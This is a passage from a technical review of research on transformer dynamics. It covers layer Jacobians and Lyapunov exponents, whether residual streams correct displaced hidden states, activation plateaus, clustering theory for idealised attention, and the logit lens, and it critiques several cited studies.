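$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5 and a gain of about 10. Ten applications of $A$ in a row bring the gain down to about 0.2. But if a layer with Jacobian $A$ precedes a layer with Jacobian $A^\top$, whose eigenvalues are also 0.5, the two together have a gain of about 100. Every layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so small eigenvalues in each layer don't guarantee that disturbances shrink over the network.

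### From random networks to decision boundaries

According to Jaca and colleagues, this kind of analysis began in 1988, when Sompolinsky and colleagues showed a transition to chaos in random recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input. Poole and colleagues (2016) and Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) developed it further for layered networks with random weights. As nearby inputs pass through the layers, they converge if the weights are small (the ordered regime) and separate if the weights are large (the chaotic regime). Training works best near the border between the two regimes, because the gradients that adjust the weights, which travel backwards through the same Jacobians, vanish in the ordered regime and explode in the chaotic one. Residual connections soften the transition, so that growth or decay follows a power of the depth instead of an exponential.

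In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained small, fully connected networks without residual connections to separate two classes of points in a plane with a circular boundary between them. The networks classified at least 98% of the points correctly. The researchers then computed the largest exponent at many inputs and found ridges of high values along the boundary. To switch its output between two neighbouring points, a network has to stretch the gap between them.

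The total stretch on a ridge levelled off as the researchers added layers, since the network only needs enough stretch to separate neighbouring points of different classes. The per-layer exponent therefore falls with depth even if the network as a whole is equally sensitive. A 100-fold total stretch gives an exponent of 0.46 over 10 layers and 0.046 over 100, so comparisons between networks of different depth should use the total stretch.

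The ridges faded as the layers became wider. In a very wide network, the largest singular value is nearly the same for every input, and the hidden layers can spread the inputs out so well that the output layer alone can separate them. Storm and colleagues checked this by leaving the hidden weights random and training only the output layer. The error fell as width increased. The hidden states of language models have thousands of coordinates, so large exponents may not mark their decision boundaries.

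Storm and colleagues also trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each to recognise handwritten digits. Images with larger exponents had a higher error rate, and the predictions of ten separately trained networks were more uncertain on them. When they gradually altered an image of a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary between the two classes and then fell again.

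Kuehn and Wöhrer found a similar ridge in continuous-depth versions of residual networks, again on a problem with two-dimensional inputs. Adding a penalty on large exponents to the training objective lowered the ridge and made the network more robust to small input changes designed to fool it. This is more direct evidence that the exponent measures vulnerability than a correlation would be.

### Which parts of a transformer layer stretch disturbances

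Jaca and colleagues measured the components of a transformer layer separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini. The gain of the MLP, without its normalisation or residual connection, exceeded 1 in every layer and tended to rise towards the final layers. They also calculated the mean squared stretch of a disturbance in a random direction, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the number of dimensions. This exceeded 1 in all but the first few layers.

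A disturbance affects attention in two ways. If $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, $X$ the tokens' states and $W$ the matrix that converts them into outputs, then one attention head responds to a disturbance $\delta X$ with

$$\delta Y = (\delta A)\, X W + A\,(\delta X)\, W.$$

In the first term, the disturbance changes how much attention each token receives, and in the second, the existing attention weights mix the disturbed states. Jaca and colleagues computed the gain for all tokens together. They started with a random disturbance and repeatedly multiplied it by the Jacobian and then by its transpose. This converges on the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, without storing the matrix. The gain exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens.

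They argue that the second term cannot stretch a disturbance beyond the gain of $W$, because the attention weights for each token add up to 1. This limit holds for each token's output but not for the whole sequence. If 100 tokens all attend only to the first token, a disturbance there is copied to all 100 outputs, and the joint disturbance is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as long, though it has not grown at any single token. This copying alone would produce the square-root growth, so the growth doesn't show that the change in attention weights caused it.

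Normalisation works in the opposite direction, according to the study. The derivative of RMSNorm, which divides a state by its root mean square, is

$$J_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h\|}\left(I - \frac{h h^\top}{\|h\|^2}\right),$$

for a state with $d$ entries, leaving out the learned gains. The bracket removes the part of the disturbance that points along the state, and the factor in front divides the rest by the root mean square. This shrinks the disturbance only if the root mean square is above 1. A state with entries of typical size 0.02 would have its sideways disturbances enlarged fifty times, so whether normalisation contracts depends on the layer and the model.

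The formula has two further consequences for pre-norm transformers. First, a sublayer's update doesn't depend on the length of its input, so a disturbance along the state leaves the update unchanged and passes through the residual connection at full size. The gain of a pre-norm sublayer step is therefore never below 1, and a gain above 1 is weak evidence of instability. It is more informative to measure how far the gain exceeds 1, how many directions grow and how fast the state itself grows. Second, the derivative of the update shrinks as the state gets longer. If the state were 100 times longer but had the same direction, the sublayer would add the same update, and the update's derivative would be 100 times smaller.

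To see how the components act together, Jaca and colleagues also added small disturbances to one token's state and followed them through the layers. The disturbances grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle layers and shrank at the end. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to the initial size raised to the power $0.993 \pm 0.007$, so doubling the initial disturbance roughly doubled the result. This supports using Jacobians for disturbances of that size.

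### Layers that come to resemble the identity

In May 2026, Fernando and Guitchounts published *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, which computes full layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They again used the last token of each of 1,000 WikiText-2 passages, with one Jacobian per passage and layer. For OLMo they did this at three points in training, including the random initial weights. The untrained OLMo is a null model, since any property it shares with the trained one cannot come from training.

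The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. In Llama it is around a million in the first five layers, between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and between 100,000 and a million in the rest. A high condition number can come from a single direction that a layer almost erases, so these values don't mean that the layers amplify disturbances a million times. The largest singular value is fairly steady through the middle and late layers, while the smallest one collapses at both ends of the network.

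About 98% of the eigenvalues are complex. These come in pairs, and each pair describes a rotation within a plane combined with stretching or shrinking. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers pass information through rotations at every depth, but a matrix with no special structure would have about the same share of complex eigenvalues. A $d \times d$ matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$ real eigenvalues, which is 51 when $d = 4{,}096$, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex.

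The main finding concerns the 64 most stretched directions. The researchers compare the input directions $V$ with the output directions $U$ in a measure called self-alignment,

$$\frac{\|V^\top U\|_F^2}{64},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the layer returns its strongest responses to the same 64-dimensional subspace from which they came, and about 0.016 for unrelated subspaces in Llama. The table gives the averages for early, middle and late layers.

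| Network | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |

The paper describes this as a shift from non-normal, rotation-dominated layers to nearly symmetric ones. Non-normality and rotation are different properties, because a pure rotation is a normal matrix and stretches nothing. A second measure, the Henrici departure, captures non-normality directly by comparing the squared entries of the matrix with its squared eigenvalues. It falls from 0.91 to 0.47 in Llama, so the early layers are indeed more non-normal than the late ones.

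Part of the trend comes from the architecture, since self-alignment also rises with depth in the untrained OLMo. Training lowers self-alignment throughout the network, most in the early and middle layers. The abstract describes the trend as learned rather than architectural, but the paper's analysis attributes it to both.

The identity matrix explains much of the rise. Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted it from each Jacobian to leave $R_\ell = J_\ell - I$, the derivative of the update alone, and found that the self-alignment of $R_\ell$ stays below about 0.20 throughout Llama. They take this to rule out the possibility that the late layers look symmetric merely because the identity dominates, but the result supports that explanation. Because $R_\ell$ is far from symmetric at every layer, $I + R_\ell$ can become more symmetric only if $R_\ell$ shrinks relative to $I$. In their measurements,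 the size of $R_\ell$ does fall, from 96% to 52% of the size of $J_\ell$. In a pre-norm model such as Llama, some of this decline occurs because the state grows longer, which makes the derivative of the update smaller.

The study also relates the Jacobians to groups of coordinates that rise and fall together across texts. In the trained OLMo, coordinates linked to several groups pass on larger disturbances than other coordinates in 24 of 32 layers, compared with none before training. The typical difference is modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Gemma, the effect reverses in 13 of 42 layers, most of which are strongly non-normal.

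### What the Jacobians leave out

Fernando and Guitchounts computed each Jacobian by passing only the last token's state through a copy of the layer. A token that can attend only to itself has an attention weight of exactly 1, whatever its state. The term $(\delta A) X W$ is then zero, so the calculation leaves out how a disturbance changes the attention weights. It also gives the token's own state more weight than it usually has in a real passage. The derivatives are therefore exact for the layer applied to a single token, but not for the model processing the full text.

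The eigenvalues and self-alignment also come from Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 passages. Averaging keeps responses that are consistent across contexts and suppresses the rest. Suppose one text makes a layer add $10x$ to $y$ and another makes it subtract $10x$ from $y$. Each Jacobian has a gain of about 10.1, but their average is the identity, with a gain of 1. Ostrow and colleagues analyse a method that decodes hidden states with averaged Jacobians. They show that the singular values of an average can differ greatly from those of the individual matrices, and they illustrate this in four language models.

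Averaging affects the rise in symmetry. It leaves the identity unchanged, because the identity is the same in every passage, while the parts of $R_\ell$ that vary from text to text partly cancel. An averaged Jacobian therefore looks closer to the identity than a typical individual one.

### How many directions survive

To follow disturbances over many layers, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians from a given layer to the end and computed the effective rank of the product:

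$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The effective rank equals $k$ if $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In Llama, it falls from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for all 32 layers. The researchers take this to mean that about seven of 4,096 directions survive through all the layers. Gemma's product has an effective rank of 5.9.

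Effective rank measures how unequal the singular values are, not how many directions pass through without shrinking. With one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, the effective rank is 20, even though none of the 101 directions shrinks. Llama's effective rank of 6.7 would also result from one singular value of 42.5 and 511 of exactly 1. Its measured singular values are in fact spread over several orders of magnitude, but this can't be inferred from the effective rank alone. Counting the singular values above a stated threshold would measure the number of preserved directions more directly.

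The starting figure of 436 also needs care, because the calculation for Llama, and for the products of OLMo's Jacobians, kept only the 512 largest singular values, so the effective rank could not exceed 512. OLMo's single-layer figure before training, 4,006, had no such limit. The paper's statement that OLMo's final value is two orders of magnitude below its value at initialisation holds only when the final value is compared with that single layer. The effective rank of the full product is about 326 in the untrained network and, in the trained one, about 42 according to the text or 55.5 according to a table in the appendix. This is a six- to eightfold difference, though the limit of 512 may hide a larger one.

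Fernando and Guitchounts then tested whether non-normality causes the narrowing. The Schur decomposition writes a Jacobian as

$$J_\ell = Q_\ell(\Lambda_\ell + N_\ell)Q_\ell^*,$$

where $Q_\ell$ is a change of basis, $\Lambda_\ell$ contains the eigenvalues and $N_\ell$ holds the non-normal part. They multiplied $N_\ell$ by different factors in every layer, left the eigenvalues alone and recomputed the effective rank of the full product:

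| Network | Non-normal part removed | Unchanged | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

In the untrained OLMo, the same operation made almost no difference. As a control, the researchers replaced $N_\ell$ with random matrices of the same overall size, which raised the effective rank to about 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The narrowing therefore depends on the learned structure of $N_\ell$, not just its size.

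They conclude that removing the non-normal part largely eliminates the bottleneck. That fits OLMo, where the effective rank returns almost to its untrained value, but in Llama it rises only to 45 out of a possible 512. On a logarithmic scale, this closes less than half of the gap to the maximum, so the eigenvalues and the arrangement of the bases must also account for much of the narrowing.

The Schur decomposition is also not unique. Listing the eigenvalues in a different order changes $Q_\ell$ and $N_\ell$, and therefore the matrix that remains after removing $N_\ell$. The size of the recovery could therefore depend on the order the software uses, and the controls do not test for this.

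The appendix states that this experiment used averaged Jacobians but does not specify which Jacobians went into the original products. The unchanged values in the experiment are close to the original ones for Llama (7.1 against 6.7) and Gemma (5.9 in both), which suggests that the original products also used averages. If so, the effective ranks describe a chain of average layers that no actual passage goes through. Products computed for individual passages, with their full context, could have higher or lower effective ranks.

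### Two kinds of alignment between layers

Disturbances grow more over many layers when each layer stretches the directions that the previous layer amplified. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. The average overlap was 0.016 in Llama, about chance level, and 0.032 in the trained OLMo, twice chance level. When they subtracted the identity first, the overlap stayed near chance in Llama, at 0.019, but rose to 0.060 in OLMo, with a peak of up to 0.15 in the middle layers.

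At first sight this contradicts Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*. They examined more than 30 language models and found that the leading directions of different layers do align, that the alignment develops during training and that it is stronger in models with better benchmark scores. A straight-line fit accounted for 80% of the variation in scores between models. (This is a correlation across finished models, which differ in much else besides.)

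But the two studies measured different things. Aubry and colleagues used the Jacobian of the update without the identity, for individual prompts and with the other tokens present. They tested whether one layer's singular directions also fit another layer's Jacobian, which requires the two layers to share both input and output directions. Fernando and Guitchounts used isolated layers and compared the outputs of one layer with the inputs of the next.

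Both findings can hold in the same network. Suppose each of ten layers takes the disturbance's component along a direction $v$ and adds the same amount along a direction $u$. The layers are then perfectly coupled in Aubry and colleagues' sense, whatever $u$ and $v$ are. If $u$ is at right angles to $v$, no layer responds to what the earlier layers added, so the ten contributions accumulate and the total gain is about 10.1. If $u$ and $v$ are the same direction, each layer doubles the disturbance along that direction, and the total gain is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

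Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling may explain the exponential growth of hidden states they observed in most of their trained models. Their derivation assumes that input and output directions also match each other, as in the second case. The low self-alignment of $R_\ell$ in Llama is evidence against that assumption, though this evidence comes from isolated layers and averaged matrices.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, tracked the per-layer exponents during the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. Training made each layer stretch disturbances more, but the directions that consecutive layers stretched became less aligned. In the toy network, such misalignment reduced the total gain from a possible 25.4 to 10.05. A rise in per-layer gain during training therefore does not by itself show that the whole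 network has become more sensitive to its input.

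## Whether the network corrects larger disturbances

A Jacobian describes how a layer responds to disturbances small enough for the response to be approximately linear, but it doesn't indicate how small they must be. Suppose a network's hidden state is a single number $h$, and every layer replaces $h$ with $\tanh(5h)$. The function tanh is steep only around 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. The table shows how two pairs of starting points change across layers, where the points in each pair start 0.1 apart.

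| Layers applied | Pair near 1 | Distance | Pair around 0 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 and 1 | 0.1 | −0.05 and 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.99975 and 0.99991 | 0.00016 | −0.245 and 0.245 | 0.49 |
| 2 | both 0.99991 | below 0.000001 | −0.841 and 0.841 | 1.68 |
| 3 | both 0.99991 | below 0.000001 | −0.9996 and 0.9996 | 2.00 |

At an input of 0, the slope of all three layers together is 125. The Jacobian there predicts that a gap of 0.1 between two inputs will grow to 12.5, although no two outputs can differ by more than 2. At an input of 1, the slope is less than a billionth, so the Jacobian predicts that even a displacement of 1.05 will shrink to almost nothing. But that displacement moves the input from 1 to −0.05, and the network's output ends up near −1 instead of 1.

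### Basins in a network that stops

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a rule maps to itself and that all nearby states approach as the rule is repeated. Its basin is the set of starting states that end up there, and boundaries separate the basins. The tanh network has attractors at about 0.9999 and −0.9999. Their basins are the positive and the negative numbers, respectively, and the boundary is 0.

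Recurrent networks apply the same rule at every step, and *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes a long tradition of analysing them through fixed points and cycles. These terms fit a transformer only loosely because it has a finite stack of different layers. Layer 11 may move a state that layer 10 leaves in place, and no steps follow the last layer to show whether a state would have stayed where it was.

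Two papers offer finite substitutes. In *Hallucination Basins* (2026), a block of neighbouring layers traps a state if every layer in the block pulls the states in some region closer to a reference state. Layers after the block may release the state. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) defines a state's plateau using the output. The plateau is the connected region around the original state in which every hidden state gives an output within a chosen radius $r$ of the original output. Its size depends on $r$.

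Every continuous network, including an untrained one, has plateaus in this sense, so finding a region where the output hardly changes is not a discovery in itself. The informative properties are the region's size, the sharpness of its edge, and how it compares with a region in an untrained network.

### Displacing the state in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts tested for attractors by moving the hidden state a long way and watching where it went. They pooled states from all layers and many texts and found the two directions along which these states vary most, the first two principal components. In the plane of these two directions they laid out a grid, typically of 10 by 10 points. They turned each grid point $z$ back into a full state,

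$$x = \mu + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the pooled states and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two directions. They then put $x$ in place of the real state at the input to one layer's attention and let the network continue. They used one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best, ending with less spread and a smaller squared distance from the undisturbed path. States displaced at layer 0 varied widely and often ended far from that path, and displacement at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. The abstract, however, describes "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers", and the discussion describes self-correction as most robust there. Layer 7 fits that description, but layers 15 and 23 are in the middle and upper parts of the network, and states displaced at layer 0 recovered poorly, so the recovery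 results support a claim about the middle layers instead.

The failures at both ends may come from the method. Layer 31 is the last layer, so only its own attention and MLP remain to correct the disturbance. At layer 0, the injected state contains an average over all depths. Since hidden states lengthen with depth, this state is probably much longer than anything layer 0 normally receives, and the early updates can barely change its direction. The state has also lost nearly all the information that identified the token before later layers could use it.

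That loss affects the successful cases too. The injected states differ only in their positions in the plane, so a path that returns to its usual place there may not have regained what the prompt contributed in the other 4,094 dimensions. The arrows in the study's plots also cover only the next 12 sublayers, or six layers, so they show which way a displaced state first moves, which is weaker evidence than a return. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such jumps may not represent the response to subtler changes, and they suggest adding noise or swapping in states from other texts.

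### Recovery or dilution

A displaced state can appear to recover even if no layer corrects it. Suppose a state has length 10 and an experimenter adds an offset of length 10 at right angles to it, which turns the state by 45°. If later layers add the same updates to the original and displaced states, the offset keeps its length. But if the original state grows to length 100 and is still at right angles to the offset, the angle between the original and displaced states falls to 5.7° and their cosine similarity rises to 0.995.

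A test of recovery must therefore compare the absolute distance between the two states with the size of the original displacement, and also measure the change in the output. Fernando and Guitchounts use an absolute distance within their plane, but they report a comparison between injection depths. A smaller final error after injection at layer 15 than at layer 0 doesn't establish that the error shrank after layer 15.

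*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) concludes that the network actively attenuates disturbances. After a vector was injected, the cosine similarity between disturbed and undisturbed states returned towards 1, and the disturbance's component along the injected direction decayed exponentially. Growth of the stream could explain the cosine result. The decay is better evidence, but the component would also shrink if the disturbance turned into other directions without getting shorter. The paper also uses attenuation to explain why late injections fail to affect the output, yet a late injection has fewer layers left to attenuate it. If the injected vector has a fixed length, a simpler explanation is that it is small relative to the late states, which are long.

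*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) measured disturbances both in absolute length and relative to the stream. It displaced states at depths 8, 14 and 20 by equal lengths in four directions. At the output, the deviation was 1.1 to 3.1 times as long as the original displacement, but the stream had grown more, by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7. Relative to the stream, the deviation was therefore 26–53% of its original size for displacements at depth 8, 51–71% at depth 14 and 79–102% at depth 20. An angle or a cosine would have made this look like recovery, because neither measures absolute length.

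At every depth in that experiment, the relative size of a random displacement fell about twice as much as that of a displacement with task-related structure. Growth of the stream alone would have reduced both equally, so the layers must respond differently to the two.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also relies mainly on angles. An intervention about an eighth of the way through the network turned the part of the state in a narrow, prediction-related subspace almost completely away from its original direction. By the second-to-last layer, the angle from that direction had fallen to between 0.19° and 1.72° in seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixtral, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, was still 4.30° off. GPT-OSS 120B was 4.70° off, and about 30° off on a more varied set of prompts.

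Dilution alone could reduce a right angle to 1° if later layers added a vector 60 to 80 times as long as the original component. The residual stream grows by more than that across the whole of Llama 3.2 1B. The later layers may well have rewritten the subspace correctly, which matters for the prediction, without removing the error.

Some models hardly recover when the disturbance comes from corrupted text. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) measured how much of the initial divergence between clean and corrupted runs had disappeared by the final layer. Depending on the type of corruption, this was 34–60% for Phi-3.5 and 21–51% for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B it was at most 5%, except when words were replaced by homophones, where it was about 35–40%. Recovery is harder here than after a single displacement, because the corrupted tokens stay in the context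 and attention can bring the error back at every layer. Still, these results are evidence against self-correction as a general property of transformers, and against assuming it in the Llama family in particular.

### Moving gradually from one prompt to another

Other studies move the hidden state in small steps to find where the output changes. In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* described "activation plateaus" in GPT-2 small. They rotated an early hidden state in random directions while keeping its length fixed, and the model's predicted probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from an artificial state drawn to match the mean and covariance of real states, the predictions began to change at once. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found plateaus around real states but not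 around random points from the same distribution.

Heimersheim and Mendel warned that the explanation might be trivial, that GPT-2 behaves oddly on states it never normally produces. A second result was that displacements towards another real state have more effect than random ones. They later became somewhat less confident in this result because a better baseline might account for much of the difference.

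Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the work to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's state after the first layer for two prompts, $A$ and $B$, and replaced the state in prompt $A$'s run with points on the straight line between them. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. If $F$ stands for the remaining layers, the output change is

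$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|,$$

with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1 in 50 values. They plotted $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, the change as a share of the total.

For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve stayed flat, jumped and became flat again. The researchers interpret the flat parts as stable regions and the jump as the boundary between them. For two prompts that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", the curve was nearly straight, which they take to mean that both states lie in the same region. But dividing by $d(1)$ hides how large the total change is, and untrained networks also give nearly straight curves. A straight curve can therefore mean either that there is no boundary between the two states or that the network has no regions at all.

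The evidence from training is stronger. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the median curve was nearly straight in randomly initialised models and became steeper in the middle as training progressed. The slope also increased with model size. In OLMo 7B, plots of the output over two-dimensional slices of the state space showed a smooth gradient before training, then separate patches whose borders sharpened as training continued. Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama, but not for Gemma.

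Dilution cannot produce these curves. If every later layer only carried the offset forward, $d(\alpha)$ would rise in proportion to $\alpha$, however much the stream grew. But a flat curve doesn't prove that the network corrects the offset, because $d(\alpha)$ is measured relative to the distance between the two endpoints. Suppose a layer adds 10 to every positive state and subtracts 10 from every negative one. The states 0.9 and 1 remain 0.1 apart, while 1 and −1 go from 2 apart to 22 apart. The offset of 0.1 falls from 5% of the gap to less than 0.5%, so the curve looks flat even though the layer hasn't corrected anything. The tanh network also produces plateaus, but it does remove the offset.

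### How the plateaus form

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced plateaus through GPT-2 Large and found that they were still present when the hidden state moved along an arc instead of a straight line. The path matters because a straight line between two equally long states at right angles passes through shorter states, where each step turns the direction up to twice as fast as at the ends.

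They found that each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary. The number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most, though early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones. The tanh network behaves the same way, since each additional layer multiplies the slope at its boundary by five.

To find out which sublayers caused the plateaus, the researchers held either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs constant along the arc. Fixing the attention outputs changed the curves little, while fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves as the original. However, that version started out with layer normalisation, so other components may have taken over its role during training.

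The MLPs' Jacobians were largest at the boundary. In a residual network, this fits better with a layer pushing two regions apart than with a layer removing errors. If an MLP's derivative is close to zero, the residual connection passes the disturbance on at full size. To remove the disturbance, the MLP would have to respond with a change of similar size in the opposite direction. The measurements can't establish which effect occurred, because Shinkle and Heimersheim reduced each Jacobian to a single number that doesn't distinguish directions.

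### Do the plateaus protect features?

One theory predicts that networks correct some disturbances more than others. If features are in superposition, the active ones interfere with the inactive ones, and the network has to suppress this noise without suppressing the features. It should therefore be more sensitive to disturbances along feature directions than along mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B. Plateaus appeared in all six, so at least one Gemma model has them.

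To get candidate features, they averaged the differences between hidden states for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated an early state towards one of these directions, or towards a mixture of two, and measured the absolute distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states at the second-to-last layer. They called the angle at which this distance crossed a threshold the plateau-breaking angle. Their model of the response to a displacement $v$ is

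$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\Big),$$

where the $f_i$ are feature directions, the weights $w_i$ give their sensitivities and $F$ is a function of one number. If $p = 2$, mixtures have no special status. If $p$ is larger, a mixture needs a stronger push than either pure direction, after allowing for the two directions' different sensitivities.

In Gemma-2-9B, the average $p$ was 2.42 for the candidate features and 2.03–2.05 for three kinds of control directions. Rotating the candidates towards random directions steadily lowered $p$ to about 2. The effect is consistent but small. With $p = 2.4$ and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must move about 6% further than a pure direction before it leaves the plateau, compared with a maximum of 41% as $p$ becomes infinite. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect candidates would make the effect look smaller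 than it is, and results from a toy network with known features support this. In that network, $p$ was 3–3.4 for the true features and fell to 2.3–2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

They also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a general robustness that the network learned, unrelated to error correction. Alternatively, they suggest, real states may occupy a lower-dimensional surface, and later layers may bring nearby states back to it. The finding that some directions have a special status would hold under either explanation.

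### What theory shows for idealised attention

Mathematicians have proved results about attractors for simplified versions of attention. In these models, depth is continuous, tokens are points $x_i$ on a sphere, and there are usually no MLPs. Each token moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \Pi_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} V x_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\big(\beta\,(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)\big).$$

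The matrices $Q$ and $K$ determine how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$, $V$ determines what token $i$ receives from token $j$, and $\beta$ controls how selective attention is. The operation $\Pi_i$ keeps token $i$ on the sphere. Since the same matrices apply throughout, "attractor" has its strict meaning here.

*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) proves that, for certain choices of the matrices, all tokens eventually gather at a single point, possibly after a very long time. The behaviour before then is more relevant to a network with a few dozen layers. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) finds that tokens quickly approach a few clusters and stay near them for a very long period before the clusters merge. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) finds the same pattern when tokens attend only to earlier ones, as in a language model. A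 recording made during this period would show clusters that look stable but are not the system's final state.

Simulations in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) show that a locally stable arrangement of tokens may not recover from larger disturbances. Ten tokens can settle into two opposite groups and return to them after a very small push. A Jacobian at this arrangement would correctly indicate that it is stable, but its basin of attraction is tiny, so a slightly larger push sends all the tokens to a single point.

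Tokens on the sphere are guaranteed to converge if $Q^\top K$ is symmetric and equal to $V$, because they then always move uphill on an energy function. Training doesn't impose this condition, and Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, studied what can happen without it. He proved that some systems of three tokens in a plane cycle forever and found strong numerical evidence of chaos in others. A system of 60 tokens, made from 20 weakly connected groups of three, had 26 Lyapunov exponents above 0.01, compared with the 20 he would expect if the groups were separate.

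These exponents are averages over 16,000 units of time under fixed matrices, whereas a language model applies each layer once. Most of the theory also leaves out MLPs, which the plateaus in GPT-2 Large depend on. Mireles James suggests that chaotic stretching might help attention form context-dependent representations, but he leaves open whether it plays any useful role in trained transformers and whether comparable structures exist in them.

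## Reading the model's prediction at each layer

A language model's output head turns the final hidden state into next-token probabilities. It accepts any vector of the right length, so one can also apply it to the state after layer 5 or layer 20. Applying it at every layer turns the sequence of hidden states into a sequence of predictions, each a ranked list of tokens.

### The logit lens

The simplest version is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write it as

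$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and softmax is the function that turns the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities. The result is exactly what the network would predict if it ended after layer $\ell$. Since the final state is $h_\ell$ plus all later updates, the lens amounts to setting those updates to zero. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as approximating the remaining layers by the identity.

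*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) uses the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct next token through the layers of Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2. Rathi applies the final normalisation to each intermediate state before the output matrix, arguing that the state would otherwise have the wrong scale. But dividing a state by its root mean square divides all its logits by the same number, which leaves their ranking unchanged. In Qwen, any effect of the normalisation on rank therefore comes from its learned gains.

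Rathi still considers the first nine layers of Qwen3-0.6B unreliable and excludes tokens whose rank settles there from the averages. But the logits of grammatical words such as determiners and prepositions rise mainly at layers 5 to 10, compared with layers 12 to 18 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The cutoff therefore probably removes many of the easiest tokens and makes the average word seem to settle later than it does.

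According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that the logit lens favours some tokens over others, fails entirely on certain models (including BLOOM and OPT) and is unreliable in early layers. Only the last layers have to store information along the directions that the output matrix reads, so earlier layers can use any directions that work for the layers after them.

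### Two readings of the toy network

The toy network's output head returns the value of $y$, so its logit lens is $y$ at each depth. Another way to read a state is to multiply each coordinate by the derivative of the final output with respect to that coordinate and add up the results.

| Point on the path | State $(x, y, z)$ | Direct readout | Derivatives of the output | Weighted readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
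| Start | $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0 | $(1, 10, 0)$ | 1 |
| After transition 1 | $(1, 0.1, 0)$ | 0.1 | $(0, 10, 0)$ | 1 |
| After transition 2 | $(1, 0.1, 2)$ | 0.1 | $(0, 10, 0)$ | 1 |
| After transition 3 | $(1, 1, 2)$ | 1 | $(0, 1, 0)$ | 1 |

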